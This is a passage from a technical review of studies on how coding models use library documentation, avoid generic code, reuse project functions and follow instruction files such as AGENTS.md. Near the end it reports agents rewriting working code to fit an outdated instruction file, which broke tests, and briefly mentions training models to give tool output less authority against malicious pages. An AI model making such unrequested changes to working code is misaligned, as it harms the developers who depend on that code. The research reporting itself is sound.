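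The F1 scores, out of 100, measure how well the models' library calls match the original programmer's. Giving the models the version number along with the code added a point at most. Giving them documentation as well raised scores 2 to 14 points above those with the code alone.

A real tool might gain less from documentation, because its searches would be worse. Kuhar and colleagues had Claude write each search query after seeing the correct answer, though they told it not to reveal the function's name or arguments. But most functions in their benchmark never changed, as *LibEvoBench* points out, so the gain on changed functions could be larger than the average gain. Kuhar and colleagues didn't run the code.

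Some of the errors came from the search. The embedding models that retrieved the documentation worked better for some library versions than for others, even though the documentation was already sorted by version.

### When documentation contradicts what a model has learned

A model may ignore documentation that conflicts with its training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 270 changes to Python libraries. The changes were released after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models tested. The libraries had deprecated or removed 45 functions, modified 128 and added 97.

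Each prompt described one change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. For example, one change was that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should use `numpy.histogram` directly. In a second round, the prompt also included the function's full documentation.

GPT-5 mini judged whether each program used the update at all, and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time. With the description alone, 75% of programs used the update on average, and 43% of those ran with the new library version. With documentation, 93% used the update and 66% of those ran. So the models usually followed the documentation, but often not well enough to produce a working program.

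Ashik and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. One asked the model to reason about the change before writing code. The other also asked it to check that the old function was gone, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented and that the code was valid Python. The model made these checks without running anything, and had to write the program again if any of them failed.

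The table combines both measures. It gives the share of all programs that used the update and also ran, calculated from the study's counts.

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With reasoning as well | With a self-check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated or removed | 31% | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| Function modified | 35% | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| Function added | 33% | 61% | 63% | 73% |
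| All changes | 34% | 58% | 60% | 67% |

Documentation made the largest difference, and the self-check added more than reasoning did. The paper's 11% figure for the two together is a relative increase, from 66% to 74% of the programs that used the update.

Modified functions were the hardest, probably because their names stay the same while their parameters change. Documentation made some results on them worse. GPT-4o mini wrote 94 working programs for the 128 modified functions when given only the description, but 87 when also given documentation. Reasoning and the self-check raised that to 96.

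Specialisation made no consistent difference. When the models were given documentation, 77% of the general GPT-4o mini's programs that used the update ran, compared with 76% for the specialised DeepSeek-Coder models and 62% for the specialised CodeLlama models.

With every addition, 195 programs still didn't use the update. In 42% of these, the model ignored the change entirely. When GPT-4o mini was asked to use `numpy.unique_values`, which was new in NumPy 2.0, it called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable called `unique_values`.

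Another 781 programs used the update but didn't run. GPT-5 mini attributed 27% of these failures to wrong parameters and 16% to false assumptions about what a function does. Nearly half had nothing to do with the update. The categories aren't fully reliable, because one of the paper's examples seems misclassified. The paper describes `genz-malek`, an option for SciPy's `cubature` function, as invented. SciPy does have that option, but it only works for integrals in two or more dimensions, and the program's integral had one dimension.

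These success rates are too low to describe the models of late 2026, since the ten downloadable models in the study had at most 34 billion parameters and came out by January 2025. But the task was easier than ordinary work, because each prompt named the function that had changed, which a programmer often doesn't know.

For upgrades, a list of changes may work better than a reference page. In *KCoEvo*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a graph that links each old function to its successor, with each link labelled as a renaming, a move or a removal. They gave models the relevant path through the graph along with the old code. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 60% to 97% for moves between major versions, and from 17% to 54% between minor ones. However, the path nearly provides the answer, and the researchers checked the code against rules, such as the right number of arguments, instead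 of running tests. A good migration guide also provides much of the answer, which is a reason to use one.

### Checking the code and sending back errors

Majdoub and colleagues' October 2026 system automates most of the procedure. One agent works out which libraries a task needs. A search tool finds their documentation on the web and extracts import statements and short examples, which the model uses to write a program. The system compiles the program and installs missing packages. A second agent then compares the program with the documentation and the task, and sends corrections back to the model.

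On 300 tasks with fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain, the system raised the share of correct programs from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3. It needed about 1.7 rounds of correction for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Llama 3. Part of the reduction in library errors came from tidier code, since 18 of the 64 errors it removed for GPT-5 were unused imports.

To measure what each part contributed, Majdoub and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.

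| Version of the system | Correct programs | Library errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83% | 114 |
| Without compilation | 81% | 132 |
| Without the agent that checks the program | 78% | 149 |
| Without the agent that identifies libraries | 76% | 164 |
| Without documentation | 75% | 177 |
| Model alone | 71% | 196 |

Documentation was the most useful part, but it beat identifying the right libraries by only three tasks. The documentation and the checks each account for only part of the gain, so a tool that only adds documentation to the prompt will probably miss many errors.

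Compilation seems to contribute little, but running the code could still help, because compiling a Python program checks its syntax without looking up the functions it calls. The outdated line `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI` compiles but fails when the program runs, because the class has moved to the `langchain_openai` package. Some of the "correct" programs may therefore not work. In the GitChameleon tests, which did run the code, a single error message helped most models more than documentation did.

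### Getting an agent to read the documentation

A coding agent can look up documentation, but it may not do so. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a January 2026 test of agents on functions new in version 16 of Next.js, a framework for building websites. Vercel maintains Next.js and wrote both the documentation and the tests.

Vercel compared two ways of giving an agent the same documentation. One was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that the agent can choose to load. The other was AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent always receives. This file contained an index of where to find each documentation page, and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the agent had learned in training.

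| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill | 53% |
| A skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent did not load the optional skill in 56% of cases. The wording of the instruction to use it also affected the results. When Vercel told the agent to load the skill first, it wrote one page correctly but missed a required change to the project's configuration. When Vercel told it to explore the project first, it made both changes.

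The percentages are consistent with a set of 19 tasks. If so, the model solved nine more tasks with the index than with no documentation, which is unlikely to be luck, but only four more than with the skill and an instruction, which could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the index from that of the instruction that came with it.

The index doesn't have to take up much of the context window. Vercel cut it from 40 KB to 8 KB without lowering the pass rate, because the agent opens the full pages only when it needs them.

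Next.js now does the first two steps of the procedure automatically. Since version 16.2, the installed package has included the documentation, so an upgrade replaces both. Since version 16.3, the development server has also added a note to AGENTS.md that directs agents to those files. A separate command collects the migration guides and passes the upgrade to an agent.

The later results below, from Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, show how much documentation still helps. A task counts as solved if any of four attempts passes.

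| Model | Kind | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | General | 18% | 46% |
| Composer 2 | Specialised | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Specialised | 68% | 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | Specialised | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both have a training cut-off two months before Next.js 16 came out, and they score the same without documentation. Opus 5.5 no longer needs documentation for these functions, but it will presumably need it for functions released after its own cut-off.

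The first four models in the table may look worse than they are, because tasks that Next.js added after their last run count as failures. The last column adds only tasks that documentation helped to solve, so it would not show any where documentation made the result worse.

### When a web search is enough

A web search is usually enough when a project uses the latest version of a library and the official documentation is current. Majdoub and colleagues relied on web search for tasks that involved recent versions.

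Searches work less well for older projects. The current NumPy documentation lists `numpy.unique_values`, which a project on NumPy 1.24 can't use. Vercel describes the same problem with older versions of Next.js, where models suggest functions the project doesn't have yet. Searches can also easily return outdated code, such as an old histogram tutorial that uses `normed=True`.

Many documentation sites keep a separate copy for each version, so the prompt can tell the agent to use the one that matches the installed version and to state which version it read. A URL that contains "stable" or "latest" will show different content after the next release. Documentation from the installed package avoids this problem, although it may lack the longer guides found on the website.

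A single search may also miss the right page. *EvoR*, by Su, Jiang and colleagues, describes a system for frequently changing libraries that revises its queries and adds to its sources as it works. An ordinary coding agent can refine its search in a similar way by using error messages, which often contain the exact name to search for.

### Updating the model instead

Retraining is the most thorough way to update a model, and the Next.js results suggest it works. By October 2026, five of the newest agents had solved every task without documentation, probably because their models had been trained on code written for Next.js 16.

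A model may also write more current code after another company trains it further. Next.js last tested Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, on the same day. Composer 2 solved more tasks without documentation (57%) than Kimi K2.5 did with it (46%). Composer 2 may have been trained on newer code, but it also ran in Cursor's own harness, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of newer knowledge.

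Newer training data can make a model worse at old library versions. Kuhar and colleagues tested StarCoder2, from 2024, on Matplotlib functions that were about to be removed. It scored 57 on those from 2023 but 39 on those from 2019, while its overall score fell only from 66 to 62. The older CodeGen did worse on newer code, and its score on newly added functions dropped from 56 for 2022, its cut-off year, to 44 for 2023.

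Fine-tuning on examples from one library is much cheaper than retraining, but it must be repeated as the library changes, and a model trained for one version may give wrong answers for another. Kuhar and colleagues suggest training on code labelled with its library version, so the model can learn which versions each function applies to. Fine-tuning makes the most sense for a company's internal libraries, as Google did with its custom model.

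Knowledge editing changes only the parameters that seem to store a particular fact. It suits facts with one right answer, but the right function to call depends on the project. If an edit made a model always write `torch.linalg.lstsq`, the code would fail in a project that uses PyTorch 1.8, which doesn't have that function.

Most teams can't edit or retrain the models they use, because the leading ones are available only as a service. Documentation in the prompt works with any of them, can differ between projects and is easy to replace after a library upgrade. Its main drawback is the extra text the model has to read for each task.

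## How to recognise and measure generic code

Generic code follows common habits instead of the project's own libraries, conventions and constraints, so it can be wrong for the project even if it runs and calls the right version of every library. A reviewer can check for it in the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes.

| Sign of generic code | How to check |
|---|---|
| It rewrites a helper function that the project already has | Search the repository for functions that do the same job |
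| It adds a popular library where the project uses another | Look at the new imports and the list of dependencies |
| It ignores the project's naming or error handling | Run the project's linter, a program that checks style rules, and compare the change with neighbouring files |
| It adds needless layers or comments | Remove them and see whether anything is lost |

There can be good reasons for any of these. The existing helper may be too slow, for example, or the project may be moving to the new library.

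### One request, two answers

Suppose an online shop has a Python function called `get_json`, which handles all its requests to other companies' systems. It uses the library httpx, pauses between retries and raises a `ServiceError` if the other system still doesn't answer. The website then shows the customer an apology. A developer asks a model for a function that gets an order's delivery status from the courier. A generic answer might be:

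```python
import requests

class DeliveryStatusFetcher:
    def __init__(self, base_url):
        self.base_url = base_url

    def fetch(self, order_id):
        for attempt in range(3):
            try:
                # Send the request to the courier
                response = requests.get(f"{self.base_url}/orders/{order_id}", timeout=10)
                response.raise_for_status()
                return response.json()["status"]
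            except requests.RequestException as error:
                print(f"Request failed: {error}")
        return None
```

An answer in keeping with the project is much shorter:

```python
from shop.http import get_json

def get_delivery_status(order_id):
    return get_json("courier", f"/orders/{order_id}")["status"]
```

Both versions return the right status when the courier's system is working, so a test of that case passes for both. When the system is down, the generic version returns `None`, and the customer may see "Delivery status: None" instead of the apology. If the shop later changes its retry rules, somebody also has to find and change this second copy.

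### Why models write generic code

The generic answer would be fairly reasonable for someone starting with no existing code. Public code contains a huge number of calls to `requests.get` and none to this shop's `get_json`, so a model that hasn't been given the shop's code has no information about that function.

Common patterns keep an advantage even when the model has some information about the project. Suppose `requests` is 50 times as common as httpx in similar public code, and the model sees a clue that is 10 times as likely in a project that uses httpx. By Bayes' rule, the odds of httpx against `requests` are then

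(1/50) × 10 = 1/5,

so a model that had learned these frequencies exactly would still choose `requests` five times out of six. An import of httpx in a neighbouring file would be a much stronger clue and could easily reverse the odds.

Training that rewards only passing tests doesn't teach a model to avoid generic code. If four attempts at a task all pass but only the one that uses `get_json` fits the project, all four get the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer that one.

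Requests also leave out much of what a team knows. Cognition says developers expect, without saying so, that code will reuse existing abstractions, follow the repository's conventions and come with tests that catch real bugs. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, argues that models can't infer one project's conventions from limited context because they have trained on many projects whose conventions conflict.

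### Popular languages and libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *LLMs Love Python*) measured which libraries and languages models choose when the prompt doesn't specify one. The study tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one specialised code model, Qwen2.5-Coder.

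To test library choice, the study used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library in the reference solution. The prompt told the models to use an external library of their choice, and each model answered every task three times. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models used it in answers to 192 of them, or 63%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 45%" is instead a share of the tasks for which models imported NumPy.

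Neither figure measures how often models used NumPy when another choice would have been better, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task. Requiring an external library could also have encouraged unnecessary imports, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they worded the prompt differently.

They also compared popular libraries with alternatives that were gaining stars on GitHub faster. The first two rows below come from the 525 tasks. The last two come from requests to write the initial code for a new project, which each model answered 100 times.

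| Job | Usual choice | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Computation with tables of data | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Charts | Matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% of answers |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16% of answers |

A library's growth on GitHub doesn't make it more suitable for a particular job. The averages also hide differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the other models used Flask every time.

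On the 525 tasks, all eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which Twist and colleagues call surprisingly narrow. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the narrow range may simply reflect the tasks.

To test which programming languages models choose, the researchers gave eight models five projects that they considered poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust. Seven of the models usually wrote the trading platform in Python, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java or C++ in 93% of its answers. Python may be a sensible language for a first prototype, but choosing it would create extra work if the team later had to rewrite the platform.

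Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the preference for Python. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for each project, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Some models didn't recommend Python at all for projects they then wrote in Python. It therefore makes sense to choose the language before asking for code.

Agents seem much less likely to add a new library when they work on an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) analysed 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. Only 345 (1.3%) added a dependency. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but much of this variety probably comes from the 1,832 repositories they worked in.

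The 1.3% may be too low. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose programmers rely heavily on small packages. They also had no comparable figure for human programmers. Still, an unwanted popular library is probably a bigger risk in a new project than in an established one.

### Duplicated code

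Rewriting an existing helper is harder to spot than a new library, because the copy may look quite different from the original. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such copies with an embedding model, the same kind of tool that code search uses. They compared every function that a pull request added with every function already in the repository, and scored the pull request by its closest match:

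score = max cos(new function, existing function).

In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents, those written by agents scored 0.29 on average and those written by people scored 0.15. Some of the difference could come from the kind of work each group did, because a pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, while one that adds none presumably scores zero. The result also comes from a single repository.

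In a larger set of Python projects, reviewers' comments were no more negative on agents' changes than on human ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers overlook duplication because the code looks plausible and works, but they measured only the tone of the comments, not what reviewers noticed.

A more direct method is to check whether an agent calls the functions it should. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 75 series of tasks on five Python libraries. Each series had five turns, and every turn started a fresh session in a repository that contained the agent's earlier code. The reuse rate is the share of existing functions used in the reference solution that the agent's code also calls. They counted a function as rewritten if the agent's code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions used inside it.

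These are the results in OpenCode, an open-source harness. All four models are general ones.

| Model | Reuse of the repository's functions | Reuse of its own earlier functions | Tests passed | Series with a rewritten function by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 50.7% |
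| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 71.9% | 69.3% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reused the most code and also passed the most tests. But code that passes the same tests can contain very different amounts of duplication. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.7 Plus different information about its earlier work, it passed 70% to 72% of tests each time, while the average share of series with a rewritten function ranged from 47% to 71%.

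Across all the models and both harnesses, the share of series with a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% after the fifth. This sounds like a steep decline in quality, but a series stays in the count once it contains a duplicate. If each turn had the same 13.8% chance of adding one, the share after five turns would be

1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%.

The better evidence of decline is that the agents' reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% in the second turn to 69.1% in the last. They had read nearly all of that code, and the instructions listed the functions and encouraged reuse, so the agents sometimes rewrote code they had already found. They also read fewer of the relevant functions in the repository's original code, down from 83.6% in the first turn to 35.4% in the fifth.

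Reuse might be higher on a real project, because Ma and colleagues deleted the repositories' tests, which often show how to use internal functions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference solutions, and a good programmer might have solved some of the tasks without the functions used in those solutions.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) also tests how code changes over a long job by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It measures verbosity (the share of code that is redundant) and structural erosion (how far a program's complexity is concentrated in a few places). Both increased faster in the agents' programs than in a sample of Python projects maintained by people. Instructions to write better code improved the first version but didn't stop the decline. The sample may make human code look better than it is, since badly built projects are less likely to survive.

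### Why maintainers reject working changes

Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests, but generic code is only one of the reasons. In the review of 296 AI-written pull requests mentioned earlier, maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human work. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Some of the AI-written changes were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, and the tests had missed these failures.

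The agents did not get the chance to revise their work that a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rejection rate could be quite different for the models of late 2026.

Pull requests on GitHub show a similar mixture of reasons. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that changes rejected for poor design often lacked an explanation of why the agent had chosen its approach. Maintainers rejected others because of timing, for example when the project had moved on. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that many of the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision had to be changed to meet the project's own standards.

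That paper also tests whether agents miss more of the relevant code in large repositories. If they do, reviewers of large projects should more often have to point them to code outside the change. The evidence for this was weak, and reviewers' comments on human pull requests showed a similar increase with repository size, so human contributors to large projects evidently miss relevant code too.

### Whether specialised models are less generic

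No study cited here isolates whether specialised training makes a model's code more or less generic. Ma and colleagues tested only general models. Twist and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder but not the general Qwen2.5, so the specialised model can't be compared with its general counterpart.

Qwen2.5-Coder's preferences were similar to those of the general models. It used Python for 95% of the ordinary programming tasks, compared with 90% to 97% for the general models. It always used C++ for a parallel-processing library and C for a system-level application, but it also always used Python for the trading platform.

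FrontierCode scores are the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the benchmark's graders consider whether a change fits the project. On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 scored 6 points higher than its base model, Kimi K3. Some of that lead could come from code that fits the project better, but the score also depends on whether the code works. Claude Opus 5.5, a general model, scored well above both, so a team that wants code to fit its project has no reason to rule out general models.

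Makers of both kinds of model now work on code style. Cursor's style rewards for Composer 2 could counteract the problem with rewards based only on tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes Cursor's separate evaluation of code and comment quality, but the report's main results don't include scores from it, so they don't show how much the style rewards helped.

OpenAI advertised "cleaner code style" when it released the general models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Sol came close to Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at a quarter of the price per token. Paying for the larger model, Astra, may therefore do little to make code fit a project better.

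A team that tests two models on its own past changes can also measure how generic their code is. It should compare only the tasks that both models solve, so that failures don't affect the result. The team can list the existing functions that the merged human versions call, then count how many of them each model's code also calls. If one model calls 30 of 40 such functions and the other calls 24, their reuse rates are 75% and 60%. The team can also count the new dependencies and linter warnings that each model's code adds. A developer should check the cases where a model didn't call a listed function, since some of the code it wrote instead may be just as good.

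### When conventional code is better

Conventional code is often easier to maintain. Twist and colleagues point out that well-known, actively maintained libraries tend to make programs more reliable and work well with other software. A new employee is more likely to know pandas than Polars, and can find more help with it online. For a small tool that doesn't need Polars' speed, pandas may well be the better choice.

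This argument is strongest for new projects, which have no conventions yet. In an existing project that uses Polars throughout, adding pandas means everyone has to maintain code for two libraries and convert data between them, however popular pandas is elsewhere.

A project's existing code isn't always a good example to follow, either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found subtle mistakes in the original. If the shop's `get_json` had a bug, for example, the best answer would be to fix `get_json` itself, so that every function that uses it gets the fix.

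## How project context and prompts change the code

Models write less generic code when they can see the project, and more of it works. In the largest test with recent models, GPT-5.4 wrote 49% of functions correctly from a description alone and 72% when a search tool added related code from the repository. Instruction files and careful wording have smaller or less certain effects on whether code works, but they can strongly affect which conventions it follows.

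A programmer can add five kinds of information to a bare request.

| Addition | What it supplies | What it costs | How well its effect is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant files | The real names, types and parameters of existing code | Tokens, and time spent searching | Well: thousands of functions, checked by running tests |
| An example to imitate | The project's way of doing a similar job | Little, but the model may copy its faults | Poorly |
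| Tests | A definition of success that an agent can check | Time to write them; code may fit only the visible tests | Moderately, mostly through error messages |
| Project rules | Conventions, commands and limits | Extra steps, and upkeep when the code changes | Well for passing tests, less well for code quality |
| The reason for the change | A way to choose between possible solutions | A sentence or two | Hardly at all |

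### Three ways to supply code

The simplest way to give a model project context is to paste the relevant functions into a chat. This works well for a change to one or two files. But the programmer has to know which files matter, and the model will guess the parameters of any function the programmer leaves out. The pasted copy also goes out of date when somebody edits the file.

Retrieval by similarity automates the choice of which code to include in the prompt. A tool splits the repository into chunks and uses an embedding model to pick the ones most similar to the request. This keeps the prompt short, and after an edit the tool only has to reprocess the changed chunks. But a chunk can end halfway through a function, and in a large repository many chunks look alike.

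An agent can instead run its own searches with commands such as `grep`, which finds exact text. It reads the current files and can follow a name from one file to the next, for example from a class to its parent. But this fills its context window with file listings and files that turn out to be irrelevant. Some harnesses therefore give the search to a second agent, which has its own context window and returns only a summary.

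*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity retrieval with this two-agent design on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. Across four models, retrieval answered 65.2% of the questions correctly and the two-agent search 46.2%. Most of the gap came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 50 points lower with the search; the other three averaged about 9 points lower. A correct answer cost $0.32 with retrieval and $0.74 with the search. The largest group of failures, 41.8%, occurred where one agent handed work to the other, so a single agent that does its own searching might do better.

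The choice of search tool seems to matter less when an agent has to change code than when it answers questions about it. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent several different search tools and checked whether it edited exactly the right files. On 96 tasks, its success rate varied by only about 4 percentage points between tools. On a subset of 30 tasks, success rates ranged from 3% to 30% across setups with different language models. They didn't run any tests, so these figures show how often the agent edited the right files, not whether its code worked.

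The wording of a request affects what a search finds. Keyword search ranks files by how many of the request's words they contain, and gives rare words more weight. Xue and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same change to the Python library pandas. When the description stated the faulty behaviour of `DataFrame.reset_index`, keyword search ranked the right file first and similarity search ranked it seventh. The original title of the pull request also contained "DOC" and "docs". With that title, keyword search ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while similarity search ranked the right file first.

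Adding likely function names, module names and error messages to the request raised keyword search's nDCG@10 score from 0.54 to 0.65 on pull requests from 2026. Similarity search on the original text scored 0.60. Combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone. A language model wrote the added terms, and it may have known the projects, which are all well known. A programmer who knows the codebase can do the same by naming the function or pasting the exact error.

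### With and without the repository

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed 2,324 functions from 58 open-source projects in five languages and asked models to write them again. In the bare version, the model received only the function's signature and a description of its behaviour. In the other versions, one of three research tools added code from the repository. A function counted as correct if the project built and all the associated tests passed.

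| Model | Description only | RepoCoder | HCP | AlignCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 50.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% | 58.7% | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 50.7% | 65.9% | 56.0% | 36.7% |

RepoCoder, from 2023, is the oldest and simplest of the tools. It retrieves similar code, has the model draft the function, and then uses the draft to search again. The draft probably helps because, like added function names, it contains words that the real code is likely to use. AlignCoder's low score with DeepSeek comes largely from JavaScript, a language its retriever wasn't trained on.

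With RepoCoder, GPT-5.4 improved from 33% to 65% in Java and from 52% to 79% in C++. Much of the overall gain came from an increase in the share of functions that built, from 64% to 85%. The retrieved code shows the model which methods exist, and a compiler rejects calls to any that don't. In Python, however, GPT-5.4 scored 42% both with and without RepoCoder.

Adding context with RepoCoder used ten times as many tokens as the bare request and raised GPT-5.4's bill for the whole test from $46 to $370, or about $0.61 for each additional correct function. HCP, which trims the context before the model reads it, achieved most of the gain for a total of $165, or about $0.26 per additional correct function. Going from HCP to RepoCoder produced 65 more correct functions at about $3 each, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

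Yang and colleagues also tested agents on writing 150 whole files. GPT-5.4 wrote 55.3% of them correctly from a prompt alone and 76.7% in Codex, where it could read the repository. Codex also let it use other tools, so reading the code may not account for the whole gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve, scoring 57.3% from the prompt and 56.7% in Claude Code, which cost nearly four times as much. On 20 of the files, Claude Code crashed, ran past the ten-minute limit or otherwise produced nothing to test. In other cases it read the repository but still confused parameter types or called undefined methods.

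The models may have memorised some of these public projects, which would raise their scores on requests without context. The benefit of context could therefore be larger on a private codebase.

A second comparison comes closer to testing the effect of neighbouring code. GPT-5.4 got 55.0% of individual functions right when it wrote a whole file at once, and 50.1% when it wrote the same functions separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 51.6% and 40.2%. The paper attributes the gains to related code in the same file, but the models had to write most of that code themselves from the file's outline and descriptions of its other functions. The result is good evidence that an outline helps, but it doesn't measure the value of a finished example to imitate.

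### What instruction files do

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md saves a team from repeating its rules in every request. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project's instructions are 818 words long, and the most common rules concern code conventions, building the project and the agent's workflow.

The most thorough evaluation, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found that instruction files had no clear effect on task success. It tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written an instruction file.

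| Instruction file | Average change in tasks solved | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model, smaller projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers, smaller projects | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. Model-written files lowered the score in five of eight combinations of agent and benchmark, and developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. Some agents' commands for generating an instruction file are therefore a poor substitute for writing one.

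Reading 800 words costs very little, so the extra expense must come mainly from what agents did afterwards. They ran more tests, searched more files and took more steps. GPT-5.2 also used up to 22% more reasoning tokens. Repository overviews, which most of the files contained, didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. Specific instructions clearly changed agents' behaviour. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

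*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on cost. The researchers ran the specialised model GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes, limited to 100 lines, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 29% less time and produced 17% fewer output tokens, but the median total token count, including the text the model read, was about 1% higher. They didn't test whether the code was correct, so some runs may have been faster because the agent did less checking.

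One useful line in a context file can save time. In a smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This is an exploratory result from five tasks, and Codex didn't speed up.

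Khatri found that an instruction file had no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code solved 53% of tasks without the file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% and 57%. The study was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point one. In one failed task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead it wrote code that retried after a failure. No general rule in an instruction file would have prevented that mistake.

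These evaluations mostly don't measure what instruction files are best suited for. A test suite passes whether the code uses the project's logging system or prints messages to the screen. The task descriptions in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues were also unusually precise, because a model had rewritten them to include the expected behaviour. All the tasks were in Python, and in Yang and colleagues' test even related code did not help GPT-5.4 with Python.

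An instruction file is most likely to help when it contains something that the agent needs and can't easily find, such as the documentation index in Vercel's test of new Next.js functions. Other good candidates are a slow test suite, an unusual build command and a ban on new dependencies. Adding more kinds of information doesn't reliably help. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction on five tiny libraries, and the fullest files didn't consistently produce the best code.

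### Rules that agents forget or that go out of date

Agents tend to follow instructions less well as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that compliance fell on average as the agent wrote more code, while the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference. A linter can enforce naming and import rules however long the session lasts, so those rules are safer there than in the instruction file, which can be kept for rules that a program can't check.

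Agents also follow outdated rules, which causes a different problem. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention, such as `print`, and all the existing code used another, such as logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

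When the file and the existing code conflicted, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex changed working code to match the file in a quarter of its runs, and the original tests failed after 17 of those 20 rewrites.

A likely reason is that the harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page or file can't take control of an agent.

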